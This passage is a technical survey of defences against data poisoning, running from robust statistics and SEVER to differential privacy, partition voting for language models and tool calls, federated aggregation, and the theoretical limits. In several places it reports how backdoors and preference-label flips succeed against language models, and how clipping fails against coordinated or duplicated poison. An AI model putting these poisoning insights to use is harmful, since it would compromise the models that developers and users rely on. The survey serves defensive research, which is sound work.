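The filter's error does not grow with the number of features. This guarantee requires the genuine data to be stable, which means that no small group of genuine records has too much influence on the mean or variance. If one removes any share ε of these records, then in every direction the mean of the rest must stay within δ of the true mean, and the variance within δ²/ε of 1. An attacker who replaces a share ε of the records can then cause an error of at most order δ.

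Diakonikolas and Kane give the value of δ, and the number of records needed for stability, under different assumptions. The table leaves out constant factors and, in the second row, logarithmic factors in the number of records.

| Assumption about genuine data | Error | Error at ε = 1% | Records needed | Records for d = 10,000, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known covariance and no more extreme values than a Gaussian | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02σ | d/ε² | 100 million |
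| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | d/ε | 1 million |

Without further knowledge of the data, no defender can improve on either error by more than a constant factor. If the genuine data are exactly Gaussian, the lower limit is σε, and a more elaborate filter reaches it when attackers can only add records. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm can beat the first row's error when attackers can also delete genuine records. The evidence is a proof for one broad class of algorithms.

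In practice, the conditions these methods require limit their use more than their error rates do. The defender needs many more records than features and must know what variance is normal. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) relaxes the second requirement by showing that essentially the same filter works when the upper limit on the variance is unknown. If ε is unknown, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of values for it and using further records to choose among the results.

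### Detection or robust estimation?

Like data sanitisation, the filter removes suspicious records, but its guarantee applies to the estimate and can hold even if some forged records remain.

Suppose that, in the example with 100 features, each value in a forged record is +1 with probability 55%. Along the direction that weights all features equally, forged records average 1 instead of 0. Both groups have a standard deviation of about 1, so nobody could reliably tell them apart. The largest variance in any direction is only 1.09. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes a published version of the filter that stops once the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 10%. This filter would therefore remove nothing, and the estimated mean would be off by 0.1.

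A more aggressive attacker gains little, because to stay below 1.69 the forged records can average at most about 3 along any direction, which moves the mean by about 0.3. This limit would be the same with 10,000 features, where forged records that are +1 in every feature would move an undefended mean by 10.

The filter also resembles a trimmed loss because it chooses the weights and the estimate together, over several rounds. As in sanitisation, however, a record whose weight has reached zero cannot return. The filter fits best under robust statistics because its error bound holds even when every forged record survives. The 2019 NIST draft would exclude it, since the draft requires that such methods do not try to detect poisoned data.

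### From means to gradients

Most learning algorithms fit a model rather than estimate a mean, but fitting often involves averaging gradients. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step against the average gradient of the loss. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) use the method of Lai and colleagues to replace this average with a robust estimate at every step, in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*.

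Robustly estimating the mean gradient can be a large improvement on limiting the length of each gradient. The L2 penalty's bound on distortion, 2εL/λ, depends on the length L of the longest gradient. In logistic regression with 10,000 independent features of variance 1, genuine inputs are about 100 long, so L has to be about 100 for the learner to accept them. The robust estimate's error depends instead on the spread of genuine gradients in any single direction, which has a standard deviation of at most about 1. At ε = 1%, 2εL is 2, while the robust estimate's error is at most about √ε, or 0.1, times a constant.

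Prasad and colleagues tested their robust gradient descent method on simulated linear regression with 10% contamination. The outliers had very large inputs and labels of zero. As the number of features grew, error rose for every other method, including least squares, Huber's loss and TORRENT (a trimming method similar to TRIM), but not for robust gradient descent. In a similar test of logistic regression, the ordinary fit got nearly every label wrong. These outliers were crude, however, because nobody optimised them against the defence. Robust gradient descent also failed to move from its starting point when the contamination was high enough.

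The proofs assume that the expected loss is convex and curves upwards in every direction. They also assume that each step uses a fresh batch of data, which would require many samples, though the experiments suggest fresh batches are unnecessary.

### SEVER

Running a robust estimator at every step is slow. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, instead train the model to completion before filtering. Their algorithm, SEVER, works as follows:

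1. Train the model in the usual way on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. Remove some of the highest-scoring examples and return to step 1. Stop when the total score is low enough.

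At the end of training, the average gradient is zero. If poison has pulled the model away from the right parameters, the average gradient of the genuine examples still points back, and the gradients of the poisoned examples must cancel it. When 1% of the examples are poisoned, their average gradient must be 99 times as long as that of the genuine examples, so they stand out.

Checking gradients can identify forged records that checking residuals would miss. In the regression example with ten genuine records, one forged record at (60, −6,000) moved the least-squares slope from 1 to −90.2. Its residual is 585, but four genuine records have larger ones, up to 912, so dropping the worst-fitting record would remove a genuine one. The forged record's gradient is about 35,100, while no genuine record's exceeds 9,200. Removing the record with the largest gradient therefore restores the correct slope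 of 1.

SEVER's guarantee requires genuine gradients to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for all parameters the learner may choose. If training has converged, then with probability at least 90% SEVER returns parameters at which the average gradient on genuine data is at most of order σ√ε. If the expected loss also has curvature of at least c in every direction, these parameters are within order σ√ε/c of the best ones. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, a small gradient does not imply a good model.

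The guarantees for specific models are weaker. For the hinge and logistic losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on excess loss of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32 at ε = 1%. For linear regression, the error bound is of order √ε, but the theorem requires a number of records that grows as d⁵, which is 10 billion for 100 features.

### Spam and drug design

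The 2018 experiments used a simpler version of SEVER that removes a fixed share of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared it with RANSAC and with defences that score examples by their loss, their gradient length or the distance of their inputs from the mean. The poison percentages below are relative to the amount of clean data.

The drug-design task used ridge regression on 3,084 training examples to predict the activity of compounds from 410 features. The attack pushed the fitted parameters towards zero. The spam task used a support vector machine on 4,137 Enron emails with 5,116 features. Its attacks used Koh and colleagues' method for evading outlier detectors.

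| Task | Poison added | Clean data | SEVER | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam, test error | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

On the drug data, most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly genuine examples. The attack was tuned to defeat those defences, so this comparison favours SEVER. But SEVER's error also remained fairly small when Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against it. The figure for spam is SEVER's worst result over all the attacks they tried at 1% poison.

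With 3% poison, SEVER's error on spam rose to 13.5% under the worst attack. Six attacks were much more damaging than the rest because the first round of filtering missed some of their poisoned emails. The model classified these emails correctly with a wide enough margin that their hinge loss and gradient were zero. After SEVER removed other poisoned emails and retrained the model, it misclassified the ones that had been missed, and they received high scores. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

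Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing the failures. A defender would not know in advance how many rounds to run, and the simpler version has no stopping rule. They also used clean data to set the strength of regularisation, and based the share of examples to remove on the true amount of poison. The experiments support filtering by gradients over filtering by loss or distance, but SEVER would probably do worse in use than it did in these tests.

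In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested defences including SEVER against inconspicuous attacks. They conclude that the assumptions behind such provable methods usually fail when attackers also try to avoid detection.

### When features outnumber records

The theory requires far more records than features, but modern datasets often have fewer. Anderson and Phillips found that the original filter then fails even on clean data. With n records and d features, chance alone raises the largest variance in a Gaussian sample from 1 to about (1 + √(d/n))². For 500 features and 5,000 records, this is 1.73, already above the threshold of 1.69 for ε = 10%. With 500 records it is 4, so the filter keeps removing genuine records even though there is no attack.

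The remedy adds a term that depends on √(d/n) to the threshold. With this correction, several filters came close to the mean of the genuine records alone, even with very little data. The most reliable, a 2019 method by Dong and colleagues, scores records over many high-variance directions at once instead of only the top one. These results hold for roughly Gaussian data with known covariance, and mostly for attackers who add records. Deleting genuine records caused a consistent error that was hard for any method to avoid.

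Robust estimation can also be easier than the number of features suggests. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) explains that the best error rates depend on the effective rank, which is the total variance over all features divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one of 10,000 independent features has a variance of 1 and the others 0.001 each, the effective rank is about 11. A multivariate version of the trimmed mean attains the best rate, but nobody knows how to compute it in polynomial time. Filters and similar reweighting methods keep the error due to corruption close to the lowest possible, and some run in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. For data too large to store, *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) adapts the approach to records that arrive one at a time.

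### Regression and unknown poison fractions

Robust regression is harder when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, an imbalance measured by the condition number κ. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes an earlier fast algorithm for Gaussian inputs that works only if εκ² is below some constant, where ε is the fraction of bad records. If κ is 100 and the constant is 1, that algorithm can tolerate one bad record in 10,000. The paper's own algorithm needs only εκ to be below a constant, which raises the tolerance to one in 100.

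Some defenders need a region likely to contain the true mean, rather than a single estimate. The size of this region depends on how much of the data might be poisoned. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the case where the poisoned fraction, ε, is unknown, and links the difficulty of computing such regions to the accuracy the defender loses by not knowing ε.

Under some attack models, defenders can make the error as small as they like by collecting enough data. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) gives an algorithm that achieves this for realizable contamination, a more restricted type. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, the same obstacle that makes the Tukey median impractical.

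### Learned features

SEVER works best when the features are predictive and genuine gradients do not vary much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions with very large variance, which raises σ and weakens the guarantee. They suggest training a neural network to produce more suitable features and applying SEVER to those.

Anderson and Phillips tested a simpler use of learned features. They estimated the means of embeddings, the vectors that language and image models use to represent their inputs. The corrected filters often improved substantially on the ordinary mean, but less consistently than on simulated data, because embeddings can be far from Gaussian. A robust mean of embeddings does not protect against poison in the data used to train the embedding model. Diakonikolas and colleagues had already noted this problem with their own proposal,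 since the defender would have to learn the features robustly too.

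## Neural networks: clipped gradients, added noise and voting

Learning features robustly means training a neural network robustly, and most of the guarantees so far do not apply to networks. A network's loss is not convex, so the L2 penalty's bound does not hold and SEVER's guarantee does not ensure a good model. Defences for networks therefore limit each record's influence rather than the model's distance from the best parameters. Clipping limits how far a record can move the model in one training step, added noise limits how much a record can change the probability of any result, and voting limits how many models a record can affect.

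### Clipping each gradient

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients of only a small batch of examples at each step. Clipping shortens any example's gradient g that is longer than a limit C before the averaging:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

With C = 1, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.

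For a single number θ fitted with the loss (θ − y)²/2, the gradient is θ − y, and clipping it at C gives the slope of Huber's loss with threshold C. In linear regression the gradient is the residual times the input x, so clipping is equivalent to using Huber's loss with a threshold of C/‖x‖, which is lower for records with extreme inputs. This removes the ordinary Huber loss's weakness against such records. In the example with ten genuine records and a true slope of 1, one forged record at (60, −6,000) moved Huber's fit to −100. If each gradient is clipped at 10, the forged record contributes a gradient of 10, while the genuine records' total gradient changes by 385 for each unit the slope moves. The two balance at a slope of 1 − 10/385 = 0.97. Six forged records at (10, 0) move the clipped fit to 0.78, compared with 0.09 under Huber's loss with a threshold of 1.

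In a network, clipping limits the effect of poison only within each step. If each example's gradient is clipped to length C, the learning rate is η and m of the b examples in a batch are poisoned, the poisoned examples contribute at most ηmC/b to that step. With η = 0.1, C = 1 and 1% poison, this limit averages 0.001 per step, or 10 over 10,000 steps. The poisoned and clean models can end up further apart than that, because once poison has moved the parameters, the genuine examples have different gradients too, and the two training runs can move towards different minima. The only limit that always holds is 2ηCT for two runs of T steps from the same starting point, since no step is longer than ηC. In this example that is 2,000, however little poison there is.

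### Following a whole training run

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute a tighter limit for a given network and dataset. For every parameter they keep an interval that contains all the values an attack could produce, and they update the intervals at each training step:

1. They work out the range of each example's gradient, given the current intervals.
2. They work out the range of the average gradient if the attacker replaces up to n examples in the batch.
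3. They move the intervals accordingly.

Step 2 would fail without clipping, because an arbitrary example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues clip each component of the gradient separately to the range [−κ, κ].

Suppose a batch of four examples has gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for some parameter, with κ = 1, and the attacker may replace one example. The average without an attack is 0.5. Replacing the 0.2 with 1 raises it to 0.7, and replacing the 0.8 with −1 lowers it to 0.05. If the parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, it ends the step between −0.07 and −0.005. Even the genuine gradients are uncertain in the next step because they depend on the parameters. The intervals therefore tend to widen during training.

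The intervals are also wider than necessary. The calculation assumes the attacker can replace a different example for each parameter, which no real attacker could do. It also allows n replacements in every batch, although the certificate covers only n replacements in the whole dataset.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this pessimism in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Its exact solution gives the worst possible attack and therefore the tightest possible certificate. They tested the method on models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. For more flips, it gave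 a valid but looser certificate.

In all these tests, the older approximate methods, including the interval method, could guarantee an accuracy of only 0%. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, which are smaller than those in the earlier work. Both the exact and interval certificates hold for only one random starting point and one order of the data. Neither method is close to certifying the training of a large network.

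### Noise and the privacy guarantee

Adding noise makes a guarantee for the whole run much easier to obtain, although it concerns probabilities instead of parameters. It comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a model from revealing individual training records. A randomised learner is ε′-differentially private if changing one training record multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^ε′. (The prime distinguishes the privacy parameter from the poison fraction ε.)

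The usual method for networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights. Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to distinguish from chance.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a guarantee against poisoning from this definition. The guarantee applies to any measure of harm that is never negative, such as the test error, or a score of 1 if a particular malicious email gets through and 0 if not.

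1. If the attacker changes one record, the probability that the harm exceeds any given level rises by a factor of at most e^ε′.
2. The expected harm is the area under the curve of these probabilities, plotted against the level. It therefore also rises by a factor of at most e^ε′.
3. An attacker who changes k records can do so one at a time, and each change contributes at most one more factor of e^ε′.

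Hence

expected harm after poisoning ≤ e^(kε′) · expected harm without poisoning.

With ε′ = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If the email had a 2% chance of getting through without an attack, it has at most a 5.4% chance after one. With k = 100, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bound is useless unless the original chance was tiny. For an original chance of 2%, the bound exceeds 100% once 40 or more records are changed.

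The proof makes no assumption about the model or its loss, so it covers neural networks. It also covers both targeted attacks and attacks on average accuracy. However, the guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data. Poisoning 1% of the data means 10 records out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million, where the factor for ε′ = 0.1 is e^1,000. A larger dataset helps only indirectly, by letting the defender reach a small ε′ with less loss of accuracy.

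DP-SGD satisfies a slightly weaker definition, in which changing a record may also add a small amount δ to any probability. For harm between 0 and 1, this adds

δ · (e^(kε′) − 1)/(e^ε′ − 1)

to the bound. With δ = 0.00001, ε′ = 0.1 and k = 10, the extra term is only 0.00016.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners, though only logistic and ridge regression. On 317 synthetic points with ε′ = 0.1, altering ten points had little effect, and the attacks became more effective as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100. On the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, they could push the private model towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. Even the best attacks did less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose, because it does not account for how the particular learner works, or that stronger attacks may exist.

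### What clipping and noise cost

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested clipping and noise separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. They use the term "gradient shaping" for any defence that reduces both differences. Their example was DP-SGD, often with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

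In the targeted attacks, the attacker made small changes to correctly labelled examples and added them when the defender retrained an existing model. The loss of accuracy in the table is relative, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50%. The noise level is a multiple of the clipping limit C.

| Model and data | Poisoned examples | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
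| Linear, shopping records | one | none | 47% | none |
| Linear, shopping records | one | C = 0.1 | 9% | under 10% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | one | none | 50% | none |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | one | C = 0.1 | 21% | 48% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | one | clipping, noise 0.4 | 21% | 15% |
| Linear, shopping records | several | C from 0.1 to 8 | at least 95% | about 1% at C = 0.1 |
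| Linear, shopping records | several | C = 4, noise 0.4 | 7% | 75% |
| Small network, shopping records | several | C = 4, noise 1 | 0% | 61% |

Clipping alone works against a single poisoned example but not against several, because clipped gradients that point the same way still add up when they fall in the same batch. Clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples the attacker needed from 1.1 to 5.4, which is a small obstacle. Enough noise does stop the attack, but it leaves the model barely useful. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, although the genuine gradients shrink as the model learns.

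They also tested attacks on overall accuracy, using a linear model that distinguishes dresses from coats. The attacker added 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. When the poisoned images had randomly flipped labels, clipping at C = 4 reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise did not help further. Clipping did not help against an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, and at C = 2 it increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. In that attack, 3,970 of the 4,320 poisoned images were copies of a single coat, and capping each gradient does little against thousands of identical ones.

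Organisations that publish models for others to adapt may benefit from training them with clipping and a little noise. When a model trained this way was later retrained without either defence, a single poisoned example succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary model. Attacks with several poisoned examples still always succeeded, but they needed 3.5 examples on average instead of 1.8.

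### Private fine-tuning of language models

*Amulet* (2025), which introduces a software library for studying how defences affect risks they were not designed for, tested DP-SGD on a language model with three billion parameters. Without this defence, 67 poisoned records gave a backdoor a success rate of 98.9%. DP-SGD reduced this to 3.6% with ε′ = 8 and 2.0% with ε′ = 1, and lowered accuracy by less than eight percentage points.

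The privacy guarantee cannot account for this protection, because with 67 records and ε′ = 1 the factor is e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹. The result is therefore evidence only about this attack, and a better one might succeed. *Amulet* cautions that whether private training makes poisoning harder or easier depends on the model, the attack and the privacy setting, and cites an earlier finding that private models can be easier to poison than undefended ones.

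The loss of accuracy also varies widely. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), which concerns the theft of training data, reports that accuracy on mathematics fell from 14.0% to 1.2% when DP-SGD was used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with ε′ = 4. With ε′ = 100, where the guarantee is practically meaningless even for one record, accuracy was still only 4.6%.

Clipping without noise looks unreliable in language models too. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measures how often testers can extract a secret from a model after planting it a given number of times in the training data. With clipping, extracting half of the secrets from one model took 50 copies instead of 10. For Gemma-3, however, clipping increased the extraction rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. With both clipping and noise, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded. These experiments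 test memorisation rather than poisoning, but a backdoor that relies on a few repeated records also needs the model to learn them.

### Losses that expect false preferences

Another approach changes the loss, for example when a language model learns from pairs of answers whose labels an attacker may have swapped. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses the loss −log σ(z), where z is the margin by which the model favours the answer labelled better, relative to the model before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives the probability the model assigns to the label.

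If each label is false with probability q, the probability of seeing a given label becomes

(1 − q) · σ(z) + q · σ(−z).

*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) sets out two losses based on this idea. One takes the negative logarithm of the whole mixture. The other, conservative DPO, takes the logarithms first and then averages them, which gives −(1 − q) · log σ(z) − q · log σ(−z). The two losses treat a suspicious pair very differently. The table shows how strongly a pair pulls the model towards its label under each loss when q = 10%.

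| Loss | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Mixture | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

At z = −5, where the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects, the mixture loss gives the pair almost no weight, much as Tukey's loss does with a record far from the line. Conservative DPO leaves the pair with most of its influence, and mainly prevents the model from becoming overconfident on pairs it already ranks as labelled. The mixture is therefore closer to a robust loss against flipped labels, but it has the usual drawback of giving little weight to correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong. It also gives little protection early in training, when z is near zero for every pair.

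Both losses assume that labels flip at random and that the defender knows q. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) relaxes this by letting the flip rate vary from pair to pair. But an attacker can flip the labels that do the most damage, including those on pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally. Trim-K, the method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, drops the most influential pairs, so it does not need to assume that flips are random.

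### Voting by separate models

A defender can also use each record in only a small part of the training. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one network on each part and decide each prediction by a vote among the networks. The method works with any kind of model because its guarantee depends only on counting votes.

A hash function turns each record into a number that determines which part the record joins. The number depends only on the record, so a poisoned record cannot move other records into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seed. A part without poison then always produces the same network.

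Suppose 250 networks vote on an image, with 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. Inserting one poisoned record changes one part, and so at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 100 by two. After 50 such changes, each class has 110 votes. If ties go to "cat", the prediction is safe against 50 inserted records. If they go to "dog", it is safe against 49. In general, the number is

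(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down,

with one vote added to the runner-up if it would win a tie. Deleting a record counts the same as inserting one. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may join a different part, so the prediction for the cat is safe against only 25 or 24 altered records.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and that are provably safe against a given number of insertions or deletions. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

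| Data | Training images | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

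An ensemble of S networks cannot certify more than S/2 changes, so a strong guarantee requires many networks, each trained on less data. With 3,000 networks on MNIST, each one learns from about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is still right 93% of the time. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to learn from so few examples, and adding networks beyond 50 lowers both the ensemble's accuracy and the number of changes it can certify. For half of the test images, the method can withstand changes amounting to 0.8% of the dataset on MNIST and 0.02% on CIFAR-10.

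The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the training set. With 1,000 networks, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images it could withstand 392 flipped labels. On the simpler task of distinguishing ones from sevens, a specialised version classified 95.5% of the images correctly and certified all of these against 5,952 flipped labels, nearly half of the 13,007 in the training set.

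The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues limit the average loss, whereas a voting certificate applies to one input, so it rules out targeted attacks on that input within the stated budget. It also needs no assumption about the distribution of genuine data. However, it proves only that the prediction will stay the same, and the prediction may be wrong even without poison.

### Voting on words and tool calls

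Text is harder to certify because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any model generates the next one, so a passage is only as secure as its least secure token.

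They also distinguish between changing an answer and producing a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". Changing two votes could tie "Sorry" with "Unfortunately", which would be harmless. An attacker would have to change seven votes to tie "Sure" for first place, for example five from "Sorry" and two from "Unfortunately". A certificate against a specific bad output can therefore be much stronger than one against any change.

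Ghitu and Wicker applied this to a one-billion-parameter model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies and fine-tuned each copy on 100. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call. The highest possible figure with 500 voters is 250, so the copies must have been almost unanimous in at least half of the cases, although the vote was wrong in about a third.

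The main drawback is computing time. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster because the copies share the other layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

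For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies each of three models with one to four billion parameters. The table shows the share of test prompts for which they could prove that the first token would not change. In a run-off election, the copies vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Poisoned examples | Simple vote | Run-off election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% to 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% to 70% | 91% to 96% |
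| 9 | 10% to 46% | 42% to 62% |

The guarantee soon fails as the reply gets longer. Even with a run-off, the certified passage averaged about eight tokens with one poisoned example and about one token with nine.

Voting may protect better in practice than these figures suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to try to make the models insert chosen names and topics into their answers. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against single models and up to 5.7% against ensembles, and the ensembles did better in every comparison. With 10% poison, every copy probably had poisoned training data, so no certificate applied. The ensembles may have done better partly because each copy was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, but the experiment did not separate this from the effect of the vote.

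### Many contributors

In federated learning, the data are already split up, because each participant trains on its own device and sends only an update of the parameters to a central server. The server averages the updates into one shared model. A malicious participant can send any update it likes, without having to poison its data. If there are 100 participants, it can multiply its update by 100 to cancel the averaging and replace the shared model with its own.

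Limiting the length of each update prevents this. If the server shortens every update to length C or less, one of 100 participants can move the model by at most C/100 per round. As with clipped gradients, small moves can accumulate over many rounds.

The server can also replace the average with a robust estimate. *FedThief* (2025) describes the standard choices. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter, where f is the number of participants that may be malicious, and averages the rest. With both, small errors add up over a model's many parameters, as they do over the features of a record. Krum instead picks the whole update that is closest to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where N is the total number of participants.

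*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compares these methods against a backdoor in a model that predicts engine wear. The backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The median and trimmed mean gave identical results because, with only four participants, both averaged the two middle values. Both failed when malicious participants coordinated an attack on overall accuracy. With six participants, the median partly recovered, but the trimmed mean still failed.

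Krum's good result may not hold in other settings. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, finds that robust aggregation methods including Krum and the trimmed mean do not stop strong targeted backdoors. It also cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which noise that hides each participant's whole contribution limited such backdoors, but only by making the model less useful. Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude in NIST's 2025 taxonomy that clipping and differential privacy can only partly mitigate poisoned updates and usually reduce accuracy.

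## What these defences cannot prevent

Clipping, noise and voting all lose their guarantees once an attacker controls enough records. Better methods may raise some of these thresholds, but others apply to every method, because beyond them the poisoned data no longer contain the information needed to find the right answer.

### Two truths, one dataset

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit of this kind for classifiers. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. In it, each record is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the attacker chooses both its input and its label.

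1. Either of two rules could be the true one, and they give different answers for some input v.
2. Whichever rule is true, the attacker can make the collected data follow the same distribution.
3. The learner has only the collected data to go on.

The learner must then behave identically in both cases, so it is wrong about v in at least one. The same is true of learners that use constraints, penalties or robust losses, because they too compute their result from the collected data.

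Suppose v is a particular kind of email that makes up a share s of genuine mail, and the attacker always submits v with the false label. Correctly labelled copies of v make up (1 − ε)s of the collected data and falsely labelled copies make up ε. The two are equal when

s = ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 5%, s is 5.26%. The email v then makes up 10% of the collected data, and half of its copies carry each label, whichever label is true. A filter that always gives v the same label will misclassify 5.26% of genuine mail in one of the two cases. Collecting more data does not help, because the copies stay evenly split.

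An attacker who can replace genuine records does more damage. If v makes up 10% of genuine mail, relabelling half of it uses the full budget of ε = 5% and produces the same even split, so the error can reach 2ε, or 10%.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a classifier can lower these limits by randomising its answers. A filter that tosses a coin for v is wrong half the time under either rule, so its error is 2.63% instead of 5.26%. With enough data, Blanc's algorithm comes as close to this figure as desired. Against the attacker who replaces records, randomising lowers the limit from 10% to 7.5%, or to 5% if the defender also has a clean sample of unlabelled inputs, which shows how common each input really is.

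Blanc also notes that the simple method of choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the collected data already reaches the limits for classifiers that do not randomise. Counting mistakes is a robust loss because each record can add at most one mistake. But Diochnos explains that finding this rule can be computationally hard, even among simple rules such as those that require a certain set of features to be present. Practical learners therefore minimise other losses, which poisoned records can distort more.

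### Breaking the premises

The second premise depends on the attacker being able to choose inputs. The attacker in Kearns and Li's argument does so much damage with 5% of the data by concentrating all of it on one input. If the attacker can only change labels on records picked at random, then at ε = 5% about 5% of the copies of v have the false label, and the majority is still right. Diochnos shows that learning remains possible in this setting for any ε below one half.

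A defender can make the first premise false by restricting the rules the learner can choose from. If every permitted rule that fits the rest of the mail classifies v the same way, false copies of v cannot create doubt about how to classify it. This protection depends on the true rule being among those permitted.

The third premise no longer holds if the defender has trusted data. If v makes up 5.26% of genuine mail, 100 trusted emails have a more than 99% chance of including it, and one correctly labelled copy is enough to show its true label. But if v is one email in 10,000, the defender needs about 30,000 trusted emails for a 95% chance of including it.

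### Hiding the data from the attacker

Kearns and Li's argument still holds when the training set is secret. The attacker has to know the true rule and how common v is, but does not need to see the other records. Secrecy can help against attacks that depend on the exact contents of the dataset.

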